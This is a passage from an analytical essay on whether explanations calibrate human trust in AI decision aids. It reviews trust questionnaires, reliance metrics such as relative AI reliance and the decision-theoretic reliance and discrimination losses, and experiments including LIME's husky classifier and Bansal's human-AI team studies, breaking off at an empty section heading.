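The objection that vigilance takes effort is harder to dismiss, since even well-founded mistrust has to be worth that effort. Justified mistrust is also good only relative to the system people currently have. If the developers could make the program right on 99.5 percent of all forms, Marta could accept every entry and lose 250 minutes per thousand forms, compared with 400 when she uses the display. In that case, they should improve the program first. An explanation that teaches users to work around a weakness is useful, but it doesn't justify leaving in a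 weakness that the developers could easily remove.

### Users who have no alternative

Mistrust is of little use to a person who cannot act on it. The pharmacist with the long queue, who relied on software she doubted, could learn from an explanation exactly which drug combinations the software misjudges and still have no time to look them up. Her mistrust would be justified, but it might only make her work more stressful. The argument for justified mistrust depends on users being able to decide whether to rely on the system, and the queue leaves her little choice.

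But most people have some options. The pharmacist might look up only the most dangerous combination, ask the patient one more question, or tell her manager. Hoffman and colleagues suggest in their 2009 essay that low trust between the parts of an organisation can help keep it resilient by signalling that it needs more resources or a different arrangement. They also ask whether people want trust from digital systems at all, or would rather have accountability and a chance of redress. A patient harmed by the software may care more about having someone to complain to than about whether the pharmacist's trust was calibrated.

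These replies depend on other people. If the pharmacist's manager ignores her, her mistrust changes nothing, and calling the explanation a success would be generous. It seems fairer to say that the explanation gave her good reason for mistrust, but the organisation failed to act on it.

### Sellers who want adoption

Developers want people to use their systems, and managers who have paid for a system want their staff to use it. Both may see an explanation that reveals the system's weaknesses as a defect. Hoffman and colleagues give this view some support. In the same passage where they say mistrust can be justified, they suggest that "perhaps the most powerful and direct" way to evaluate an explainable system at work is to see how easily prospective users adopt it.

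The developers of early medical expert systems found that doctors would not accept a program's diagnosis on faith, which led to the first AI systems that gave explanations. Adoption was a sensible test of those explanations because the doctors were sceptical and wanted reasons. But Hoffman and colleagues add that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations, and may choose a system simply because it offers some. A seller could then pass the adoption test with an explanation that helps nobody recognise an error.

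Buyers have more reason than sellers to welcome justified mistrust, because buyers bear the losses from missed errors. The wholesaler loses 1,500 minutes per thousand forms if Marta accepts everything and 400 if she mistrusts the marked forms, while the seller gets the same price either way. Adoption is therefore evidence about an explanation only if the people adopting the system have already seen where it fails. Even then, it matters what they adopt it for. A wholesaler who bought the program for neat forms and kept entering the smudged ones by hand would have understood it very well, though the seller might be disappointed.

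### Suspicion of everything

Paul, who works beside Marta, mistrusts every entry the program makes. Suppose a researcher gives both of them the 30 forms the program misread and asks which entries they doubt. Paul doubts all 30 and Marta doubts 26. Paul looks more discerning on this test, although he hasn't distinguished between any two forms.

The difference between Paul and Marta appears only when the researcher includes the 970 forms that the program read correctly. Paul doubts all of those as well, and Marta doubts 174. Visser and colleagues write that people should refrain from relying on a system "if, and only if," it would be wrong to rely on it. Paul meets the "if" condition because he doubts every form the program misread, but he fails the "only if" condition because he also doubts the forms it read correctly.

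Paul's habit of checking every form can still be the right policy. If each missed error wasted 1,000 minutes, he would lose 1,000 minutes on a thousand forms by checking them all, while Marta would lose 4,200 by checking only those that the display marks. But Paul would check just as much if missed errors wasted little time or the program were perfect, so he is right by luck, like Petra, the doctor who mistrusted a bad program because she dislikes all computers.

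An explanation can also produce this kind of suspicion, for example if it lists a program's worst mistakes but leaves out how rare they are and which forms they occur on. If such an explanation made Marta behave like Paul, she would catch 30 errors in a thousand forms instead of 26. At the wholesaler, catching those four extra errors would take her ten more hours of work than it saved.

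## Measuring whether trust is justified

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Suppose a program sorts hotel reviews into genuine and fake ones and is right 80 percent of the time. A user rates her trust in it at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Her rating doesn't show whether she trusts the program too much, too little or about the right amount. Ratings and accuracy have no common unit, and another user who expects the same performance may circle 3 because one error in five seems a lot to him.

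Ratings are more useful for comparing people's responses to better and worse versions of a program, as in Jacovi and colleagues' causal test for warranted trust. However, they still don't show whether the difference is large enough.

A researcher can avoid the problem of units by asking users how many of the next 100 reviews the program will classify correctly. An answer of 95 would clearly be too high. But this question measures a belief, and Lee and See define trust as an attitude. A single figure for the whole program would also hide errors that cancel out, as Anna's did in the factory.

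### What the questionnaires ask

Hoffman and colleagues criticize the questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, which includes statements such as "I am wary of the system". They find it unclear what integrity would mean in a machine, and they see no need to ask participants how familiar they are with a system when the researcher already knows. They also think the statements about deception, underhandedness, suspicion and wariness all seem to measure the same thing. That last complaint goes too far, since Ruth was wary of the radar program in melting snow but never suspected it of deceiving her.

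One trust scale for explainable AI has eight statements, most adapted from Cahour and Forzy's scale for people learning to use cruise control. Users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that the tool is reliable, works quickly, has predictable outputs, and does better than a novice would. They also rate how much they agree that they are confident in the tool, will get the right answers by relying on it, are wary of it, and like using it to make decisions.

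A high score on this scale does not necessarily mean that trust is justified. The statement about reliability includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Someone who knows that the review program is wrong one time in five should disagree, while a novice who thinks computers are infallible will agree strongly. The novice gets the higher score, and the scale does not indicate what the score should be.

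Hoffman and colleagues insist that any measure of trust in explainable AI must register negative states such as mistrust, but only one of their eight statements, the one about wariness, does so directly. A user who strongly agrees with all eight still averages 4.5 out of 5, even with her wariness score reversed, so the average hides her mistrust, as it can on the Jian questionnaire. Researchers would do better to report the wariness score separately and to ask about wariness for each kind of task.

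Hoffman and colleagues advise researchers to measure trust repeatedly, because none of the scales they reviewed treats trust as a process. Researchers usually give participants a scale once, after they have finished their tasks. Hoffman and colleagues would have participants rate some of the scale's statements after individual recommendations or explanations, and complete the full scale partway through and again at the end. A series of ratings could show that a user became wary after a strange mistake and regained trust after an explanation, whereas a single rating would show only how much the user trusted the system at the end.

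Researchers still need to compare a series of trust ratings with how well the program performed at each point. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a user's trust fell when the program did badly on a batch of reviews. Repeated questions may also change the user's trust, since someone asked every few minutes whether she is wary may start looking for reasons to be wary.

Researchers have good methods for checking a trust questionnaire, but those methods don't show whether the trust is justified. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, compared questionnaires on trust in automation and found many competing concepts and uneven testing. Many researchers make up their own questionnaires, so their results are hard to compare. Razin and Feigh focus particularly on internal consistency, which is how well people's answers to different statements about the same thing agree.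 They want Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure, to be at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one, but below 0.95, because a higher figure suggests that some statements are redundant.

The officers of the Royal Majesty would probably have rated the GPS highly on every statement about reliability. Their answers would have been very consistent even though their trust in it was misplaced.

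People who say they rely more on an AI system tend to follow its recommendations more often. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated reliance and their behaviour, which leaves about 82 percent of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The correlation also doesn't show whether the participants who followed the system more often were right to do so.

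### Counting what people do

Many researchers look at behaviour to measure whether trust is justified. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, chosen from 729 search results, that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, participants first gave their own answer, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. The order matters because if a participant sees the advice at once and gives the same answer, the researcher can't know whether she relied on it or would have given that answer anyway.

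Two simple measures use only how often people and systems agree:

agreement rate = final answers that match the system's ÷ all answers

switching rate = disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

Neither takes account of whether the system was right. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the user switches to the system's answer, out of all cases in which the user is wrong at first and the system is right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the user keeps their own answer, out of all cases in which the user is right at first and the system is wrong.

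| User's first answer | System's answer | User then | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Higher relative AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Holds firm | Lower relative AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Holds firm | Higher relative self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Lower relative self-reliance |

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can each be misleading on their own. Someone who always follows the system scores 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

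### Two users who switch equally often

Suppose two people use the program that sorts hotel reviews, and each disagrees with it on 100 reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so one side is right in every disagreement. For each person, the program is right in 60 cases and the person in 40.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the program is right (60 cases) | 45 | 55 |
| Switches when the program is wrong (40 cases) | 30 | 20 |
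| Switching rate | 75% | 75% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 92% |
| Relative self-reliance | 25% | 50% |
| Correct final answers | 55 | 75 |

Both users switch 75 times, so a researcher who counted only switches would find no difference between them. They might also give the program the same rating on a questionnaire. But B ends with 75 correct answers and A with 55, fewer than the 60 A would have got by always following the program.

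A switches in three cases out of four whether the program is right or wrong, and would do as well on average by switching at random at that rate. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to 100 percent for anyone who, like A, switches equally often whether the program is right or wrong. B's figures add up to 142 percent because B switches more often when the program is right. Both figures are needed to see this difference.

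These measures need many cases. A participant might judge 20 reviews with a program that gets 80 percent of them right, when she would get 70 percent right on her own. If their errors are unrelated, she will be right and the program wrong in fewer than three cases on average. Her relative self-reliance will depend on what she does in those few cases. A researcher can pool results from many participants, but then learns little about any one of them.

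Papers also use the same word for different quantities. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of the 22 studies measured "over-reliance". One formula they give divides the number of times a user switches from a right answer to a wrong one by the total number of initial disagreements. By that formula, A's over-reliance is 30 percent. Dividing by the number of cases in which the program was wrong would make it 75 percent.

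Definitions of over-reliance also vary. Ten of the studies used what Raees and Papangelis call the *traditional view*, in which a user over-relies whenever her final answer matches a wrong answer from the system, even if she made the same mistake before she saw the system's answer. Another 10 used a definition from Schemmer and colleagues, which excludes cases where she had already made the mistake. The remaining two used a *dominance view*, which concerns whether the technology's influence made people's decisions better or worse. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance.

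The choice of measure can decide whether an explanation seems to have worked. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart. If a system is right more often than the user when they disagree, anything that makes the user follow it more tends to improve the overall score. User A, for example, could gain five correct answers just by following the program every time.

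Reporting both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, makes it easier to recognise when explanations raise one but lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, found that explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance.

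### Relying too often, or on the wrong cases

A did worse than the program would have done alone, which suggests A should have relied on it more. But A accepted 30 wrong answers and rejected only 15 right ones, which suggests A relied on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out the same contradiction in published experiments. They attribute it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. This definition does not separate how often a person follows the system from how well she chooses when to follow it.

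Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own, which for A and B is the switching rate. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right about a case like this one, but she doesn't know the right answer.

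Suppose that 50 of the 100 disagreements concern long reviews and 50 concern short ones, and that the program is right about all of the long reviews but only 10 of the short ones. An ideal decision-maker would follow the program on long reviews and keep the user's answer on short ones, getting 50 + 40 = 90 right. Guo and colleagues call this score the *rational benchmark*. If the decision-maker had to treat every case alike, she would do best to always follow the program, getting 60 right. This score is the *rational baseline*. The difference of 30 is the most that anyone can gain by deciding case by case.

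Now suppose that the ideal decision-maker had to follow the program exactly as often as A and B do, in 75 cases. She would choose all 50 long reviews and 25 of the short ones. On average she would be right about the 50 long reviews, 5 of the short ones on which she followed the program, and 20 of the short ones on which she did not, a total of 75. Her score divides a person's loss into two parts:

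reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ (R − R0)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ (R − R0)

Here R is the rational benchmark (90), R0 is the rational baseline (60), Rm is the score an ideal decision-maker would get by relying as often as the person did (75), and B is the person's actual score.

| | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 55 | 15 ÷ 30 = 50% | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% |
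| User B | 75 | 15 ÷ 30 = 50% | 0 |

A and B both follow the program too often. B loses points only for this, and does as well as anyone could who follows the program 75 times. A also follows it on the wrong cases.

The two users therefore need different help. Suppose a researcher advised both to follow the program 50 times, the ideal rate, instead of 75. B could stop following it on the 25 short reviews and get 90 right. But if A kept choosing cases at random, A would follow the program in 30 cases where it was right and 20 where it was wrong, and would get 50 right overall, five fewer than before. The right overall rate of reliance doesn't help A without what Lee and See call resolution, so A needs to learn how the program's accuracy differs between long and short reviews.

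Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI system's help. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because people relied on the system too much. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed it more often than was ideal, but they find that this reduced their performance very little and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. They suggest that explanations should show people where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, rather than aim to adjust their overall trust.

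In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting their answers instead of following the AI every time. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. Calculating that gain requires only the participants' first answers and the AI's answers, so a pilot study could have shown this in advance.

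In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues found that participants did better when they estimated the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested than when they had to predict yes or no. A person may trust a risk score to a sensible degree and still handle it badly when she has to turn it into a decision.

Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs, so, as with Marta's order forms, how much is lost through an error matters as well as how often errors happen. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures count all errors equally.

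The weak point of this method is the ideal decision-maker's score, which depends on how likely the AI is to be right about each kind of case. When every case is a different piece of text, nobody has enough data to estimate that likelihood. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated each case as its own kind, which comes close to letting the ideal decision-maker see the answers. Real people will score poorly by comparison, and some apparently poor discrimination may reflect differences that nobody could have detected. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower estimate of the ideal score, and report that their conclusions held.

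### What participants could have known

Holding people to an ideal standard is fair only if they had the information to meet it. A and B could have known that the program does badly on short reviews only if someone told them or they saw enough results to work it out. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational participant could have found the best decision from the information provided. She would need to know which situations are possible, which choices she has, how the researchers will score her, and enough about how the evidence relates to the truth.

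Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights with help from a model that predicts delays. Participants learn that the model is right 80 percent of the time, see its confidence in each prediction, and lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is late or refuse one that is on time. The group that also sees explanations follows wrong advice more often, and the experimenters conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But the experimenters do not tell participants how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure means. Because participants have to guess, and may guess differently from one another, Hullman and colleagues would not call their decisions biased.

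This problem seems to be common. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI, and 39 of them drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. The conclusions of the other 29 may still be correct, but the researchers cannot rule out that participants were sensibly solving a slightly different problem.

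When participants have enough information, Hullman and colleagues can ask where the participants went wrong. They may have started with false expectations, misread the display, failed to revise their beliefs correctly, or chosen badly given what they believed. An explanation might correct only some of these errors. For example, a clearer display would help a user who misreads the confidence figure, but not one who reads it correctly and ignores it.

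Hullman and colleagues also judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, not by how it turned out. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast makes rain likely has decided well even if it stays dry. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, however, depend on outcomes. If the program is right about nine long reviews in ten, a user who follows it on all ten will get a lower relative self-reliance score if her own judgment of the tenth was right, even though she did what the evidence supported.

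Measures that compare each decision with the right answer assess fit, while Hullman and colleagues assess grounds by asking what the person had reason to do. They would probably not fault Omar, the doctor whose skin program got worse without his knowledge, although his wrong diagnoses would lower his score for fit. To measure justified trust in Hoffman's sense, a researcher would have to report both results.

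Even then, Nadia, who trusted a good program for its looks, might go unnoticed, because she would mostly be following correct advice. A researcher needs different questions to find out why she follows it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking users to predict what a system will do in typical and unusual cases, and to explain its output in rare or strange ones. Nadia would probably do poorly on the unusual cases. These questions test her understanding of the program, but a user could have good grounds for trust, such as a published test, without understanding much, so the researcher should also ask what evidence she has.

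### Problems without a known answer

All of these behavioural measures require a correct answer, or at least a way to score decisions. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many important decisions have neither. Their example is a hiker who comes to a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. A program recommends the left path because it is shorter, and she takes it. The path is indeed shorter, but it has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

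The hiker did well by the measures described so far, because she relied on correct advice. Benk and Sokol think this shows how narrow the measures are. They argue that trust calibration assumes that someone knows the correct answer, that the benchmark for judging the system is stable, and that the decision problem is fixed before the system gives its advice. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone who knew the area, but a study that measured only whether she accepted the program's path would not account for these alternatives.

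Benk and Sokol call problems that meet these conditions *small-world* problems, in which people can list the options, the possible situations and their consequences. In a *large-world* problem, some of these are unknown and perhaps unknowable. They report that the statistician Leonard Savage, whose work underlies much of rational choice theory, thought it ridiculous to apply that theory to large worlds. They accept that calibration is useful in small worlds, but object that researchers have extended it to medicine, law enforcement and personal advice without checking whether its assumptions still hold.

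A hiker may need to know which path is safer when a program has only told her which is shorter. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the program keeps a contract about distance and has none about safety, so her trust is justified for distance and unjustified for safety. A researcher could measure the two separately under either Lee and See's account or Hoffman's, but someone has to realise that safety is the contract that matters. If neither the hiker nor the researcher does, the study will find her trust justified even if she gets hurt on the path.

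Benk and Sokol's argument is stronger where no correct answer exists. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. If someone asks a chatbot whether to move abroad to look after a parent, a researcher can't determine whether the user or the chatbot was right, and so can't calculate relative AI reliance. Raees and Papangelis likewise observe that researchers have developed these measures mostly on classification tasks, and that the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer. Parts of personal advice may still be checkable, such as what the chatbot says about visa rules, and a user's trust in it on those points can be justified or unjustified in the ordinary way.

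Their argument about a stable benchmark is harder to answer, because advice can change what people want. Suppose the chatbot persuades the user that her career matters more than she thought, and she stays at home and is content. The advice was bad by her earlier values but good by her present ones. The framework of Guo and colleagues can score her decision by either set of values, but it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

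Benk and Sokol discuss both papers that use decision theory. They say that Guo and colleagues' framework works only because the decision problem is already settled. They welcome Hullman and colleagues' finding that many experiments leave the problem underspecified. But they reject the suggestion that studies outside the utility-based framework should mostly just describe what people do, arguing that this rules out the decisions of most interest.

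This last objection seems too strong. Hullman and colleagues set a condition for claims that people decided *badly*, and anyone who makes such a claim needs some standard of deciding well. Their framework can also include more options than accepting or rejecting advice. A study of hikers could let them wait, turn back or ask for a map, and score each choice by the time and injuries it led to. But the study would cover only the options and harms the researchers had thought of, which is a serious limitation in a large world.

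Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by its process: how well the person's framing of the problem represented her goals, and whether she chose a suitable strategy. They admit that this is difficult, and that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after a head injury. They don't give a scoring method that two researchers could apply to the same hiker and expect to agree on. Until someone does, their argument limits where the existing measures apply but doesn't provide a replacement.

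Hoffman's view of trusting as a process of exploration addresses some of their concerns. A hiker who had explored the program on easy walks might have learned that it ignores shelter. Repeated measurements of her trust could show her becoming warier of the program in bad weather.

But Hoffman also relies on the idea of a competence envelope, and identifying where a system performs well requires a standard of good performance. Users and researchers could probably agree on a standard for the hiking program that included distance, shelter and safe footing. They might agree on very little besides the visa rules when judging a chatbot's advice about caring for a parent.

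## Whether explanations of decision aids calibrate trust

Hoffman and his co-authors expect an explanation to affect trust indirectly. In their causal model, a good explanation satisfies the user, a satisfied user forms a better mental model of the system, and the better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They present this causal model as a hypothesis and recommend measuring its steps separately, since any step could fail.

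Most experiments with decision aids do not measure the middle steps of this chain. Researchers show an explanation to one group and not to another, then compare how often each group follows right and wrong advice. If the groups do equally well, the researchers cannot tell which step failed. Even these experiments are scarce compared with technical work. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, cites findings that fewer than 1 percent of studies in explainable AI involve users.

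### Feeling that one understands

Hoffman and colleagues separate the *goodness* of an explanation from users' *satisfaction* with it. Independent researchers judge goodness in advance, using a checklist. Satisfaction is how far users feel, after receiving the explanation, that they understand the system. In slides, Hoffman (2019) listed fidelity, meaning whether an explanation is true to the system, among the criteria for goodness. His list of judgements for users omits fidelity but includes "instills trust". Users usually can't tell whether an explanation is true, so there is little point in asking them, but a false explanation can satisfy them for the same reason.

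The satisfaction scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 to 5. Seven cover whether users understand the system and whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed, complete, useful for their goals, and informative about how to use the system and how accurate it is. The eighth is that the explanation lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to. This is very close to calibration, but the rating records only users' opinions of their own judgement. A user who is wrong about when to trust the system can agree with the statement as strongly as one who is right.

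To test the scale, Hoffman and colleagues had a few experts write good explanations of everyday technology, and wrote bad ones themselves. According to one of the bad ones, computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up where earlier hurricanes went from the same starting point. The good version describes a mathematical model that divides the atmosphere into small regions and calculates how air moves between them. The bad one is shorter and easier to follow, and a reader who believed it might feel she understood hurricane forecasting perfectly.

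Eight students and junior researchers rated the explanations. The good ones scored 42.75 points on average and the bad ones 30. The difference was large but, with so few raters, only marginally significant (p < .08). The bad explanations were also sparse and contained irrelevant details, so the result doesn't show that anyone noticed the false statements.

A satisfying explanation may also fail to improve the user's mental model. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated how well they understood complex systems until someone asked them to explain what they knew. They warn that an explanation can suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed model, for instance by giving the user too much detail or no way to ask questions. First impressions can make this worse. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay users, notes that how a system is first presented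 can anchor the mental model people form later.

A better mental model does not guarantee better performance. A user may know exactly which cases a program handles badly and still do no better than the program on them. People can also perform well without a sound model, as in one experiment that Hoffman and colleagues mention, where people ran a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was poor and in some respects wrong.

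### Trust in a whole system

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had participants search photographs of terrain for camouflaged soldiers, with help from a fictitious "contrast detector" whose error rate the researchers varied. Participants initially assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. Those who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

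Explaining why an aid makes errors can lead people to excuse them. If someone hears that the detector sometimes mistakes the shadow of a tree for a man, the next false alarm will seem understandable, and she may forgive it. But she still doesn't know whether this happens once in 100 photographs or once in three, and she needs that figure to decide how far to trust the aid. Forgiving the error moves her trust towards the right level if the detector is good, but further from it if the detector is bad. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, take from Dzindolet's work the broader conclusion that trust affects how much people rely on a system, whatever its actual ability.

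Explanations can also reduce unjustified trust. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, a method that marks the parts of an input that most influenced a prediction. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations, and three trusted it after seeing that they highlighted the snow instead of the animal. The number who mentioned snow as a possible basis for the predictions rose from 12 to 25.

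This is the best case for Hoffman's model, because the explanation seems to have improved the students' understanding and their trust fell with good reason. Unlike Dzindolet's participants, who learnt that errors were possible, Ribeiro's students saw what was wrong. It was also an easy case, because the flaw affected the whole classifier and was visible at a glance, and the students knew enough to see why it mattered.

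In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate explanation on 196 people, who had to choose between programs that recognise handwritten digits. All participants first compared two programs by their accuracy figures. One scored 99 percent on its first test but only 80 percent on validation, which checks how well a program copes with new images, while the other scored 95 and 90. Participants rightly trusted the second program more, because the first may have memorised its examples.

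A hundred of the participants then compared two more programs with identical accuracy figures. This time they saw a global explanation (a map of the whole data set, with each image marked as certain or uncertain for the program) alongside local ones (a few of the images themselves). On a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust, the program with less uncertainty averaged 2.91 and the other 3.51. The explanation therefore helped people distinguish two programs with the same accuracy.

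It is less clear whether participants had a good reason for telling the programs apart. Of those who said how they had judged, 36 had looked at how many images the program marked as uncertain, and 29 at whether its labels made sense, for example whether the "uncertain" digits were in fact badly written. Checking the labels is a sound method, but counting the uncertain images would favour any overconfident program, because such a program marks hardly anything as uncertain. Both methods led to the same program in this experiment, so both groups look equally well calibrated.

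The results also cast doubt on the first step of Hoffman's model. The map helped people judge programs, but when Newen and colleagues used Hoffman's satisfaction scale, they found no significant difference between people who saw the map and 96 others who saw only two accuracy percentages. They also report that participants mistrusted the visual explanation more and call this difference significant, but its p-value of .070 is above their own threshold of .05.

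### Trust in a single answer

Users of a decision aid usually have one system, rather than a choice of two, and need to know whether to follow its advice in each case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran two experiments on this question. Participants read a short profile from the 1994 US census, such as a married 50-year-old executive, and guessed whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own answer and a model's. After 20 practice profiles, each participant judged 40 more, which the researchers had selected so that the model's confidence was high for some and low for others.

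In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw a confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Without the score, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the score, they switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80 percent, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60 percent. The score calibrated their reliance even when they had to hand a decision over to the model without seeing its answer.

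Yet their final answers were no more accurate. The model was right 75 percent of the time and the participants 65 percent, and the participants also did badly on the profiles that the model often got wrong. Suppose the model gets 55 out of 100 hard profiles right and a person alone gets 52. She is right to have little trust in the model on those profiles, but she gains nothing by using her own judgement instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that calibration would help more when people have information that the model lacks. They had tried to give participants this advantage by withholding marital status from one version of the model, but it made no significant difference.

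In the second experiment, participants saw a local explanation instead of a score. This was a bar chart showing how far each attribute, such as age or occupation, pushed the prediction up or down. Zhang and colleagues had hoped that a chart with no dominant bar would warn people that the model was unsure, but it didn't seem to. People switched about as often as those who had seen neither chart nor score, and just as evenly across confidence levels.

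However, only nine people saw the chart, and the researchers compared them with groups of nine from the first experiment. With groups this small, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. They did detect the effect of the confidence score, so the chart probably has less effect than the score, but the experiment can't rule out that the chart has some effect.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had far more participants, 1,626 in all. They judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. In many earlier experiments the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so they could do well by simply following it. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI and people working alone were about equally accurate. The AI was right on 84 percent of the 50 reviews and 65 percent of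 the 20 law school questions. A bonus for scoring above 90 percent on the reviews gave participants a reason not to copy the AI.

People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than the AI alone or people alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89 percent of the time. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, were right 88 percent of the time, not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

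On beer reviews and law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects are not visible in the overall averages. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If explanations lead a participant to answer one more of those 42 correctly and one fewer of the other 8, her score stays the same, although she has become easier to mislead.

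Better explanations didn't solve the problem. A member of the team wrote some by hand, including a plausible argument for every possible answer to the law school questions, even the wrong ones. The best of these explanations argued for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. Of the participants who saw them, 63 percent found the AI's help useful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Readers can't use an argument to choose between answers if the wrong answer comes with one just as good, so it is not surprising that the arguments persuaded them whether the answer was right or wrong.

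The exception was the book reviews, where explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5 percent on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learnt to rely on it less, although other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

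The highlights on the reviews came from LIME, the method that had exposed the husky classifier, and Ribeiro also co-wrote Bansal's paper. The students in Ribeiro's husky study had to decide whether a classifier was sound, and highlighted snow was good evidence that it wasn't. Bansal's participants instead had to decide whether a particular review was positive. A highlight on "refreshing" shows that the AI relied on a sensible word, but the review may still be negative if the reviewer was being sarcastic.

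Some local explanations do better. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments in which Chen and colleagues gave non-experts AI advice with no explanation, with highlighted features or with examples of similar cases. One of the two tasks used the same census data as Zhang's. Only the examples improved overall performance in either task, and on the census data people who saw highlighted features did worse than those who saw no explanation. Examples may help because they are evidence about the answer. If two people with almost the same job, age and education both earned less than $50,000, there is reason to doubt a prediction that a third earns more, however the model reached it. But the 2024 experiment on explanation styles found that examples don't always help people resist wrong advice.

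### A sign of competence

One account of these mixed results is that people take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without weighing the explanation's content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the belief that explanations calibrate trust among the field's false assumptions. It relies on an experiment that supports this account, in which the presence of an explanation was enough to increase trust and overreliance.

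If this is right, people should trust explainable systems more, and they do. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. But the same correlation would appear if explainable systems were better and users had noticed, or if users had trusted good systems too little and explanations had corrected this, so its size doesn't show how much of the extra trust was justified.

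If people don't weigh explanations, it might help to use *cognitive forcing functions*, which make them think, for example by making them wait before an explanation appears. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) calls these promising because they reduce overreliance, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that they also make people follow correct advice less often. Bansal found the reverse effect with explanations, which increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice. Neither effect calibrates trust, because acceptance shifts in the same direction whether the advice is right or wrong. People also did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a designer who chose the version with the highest satisfaction ratings might have chosen the wrong one.

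### The cost of checking

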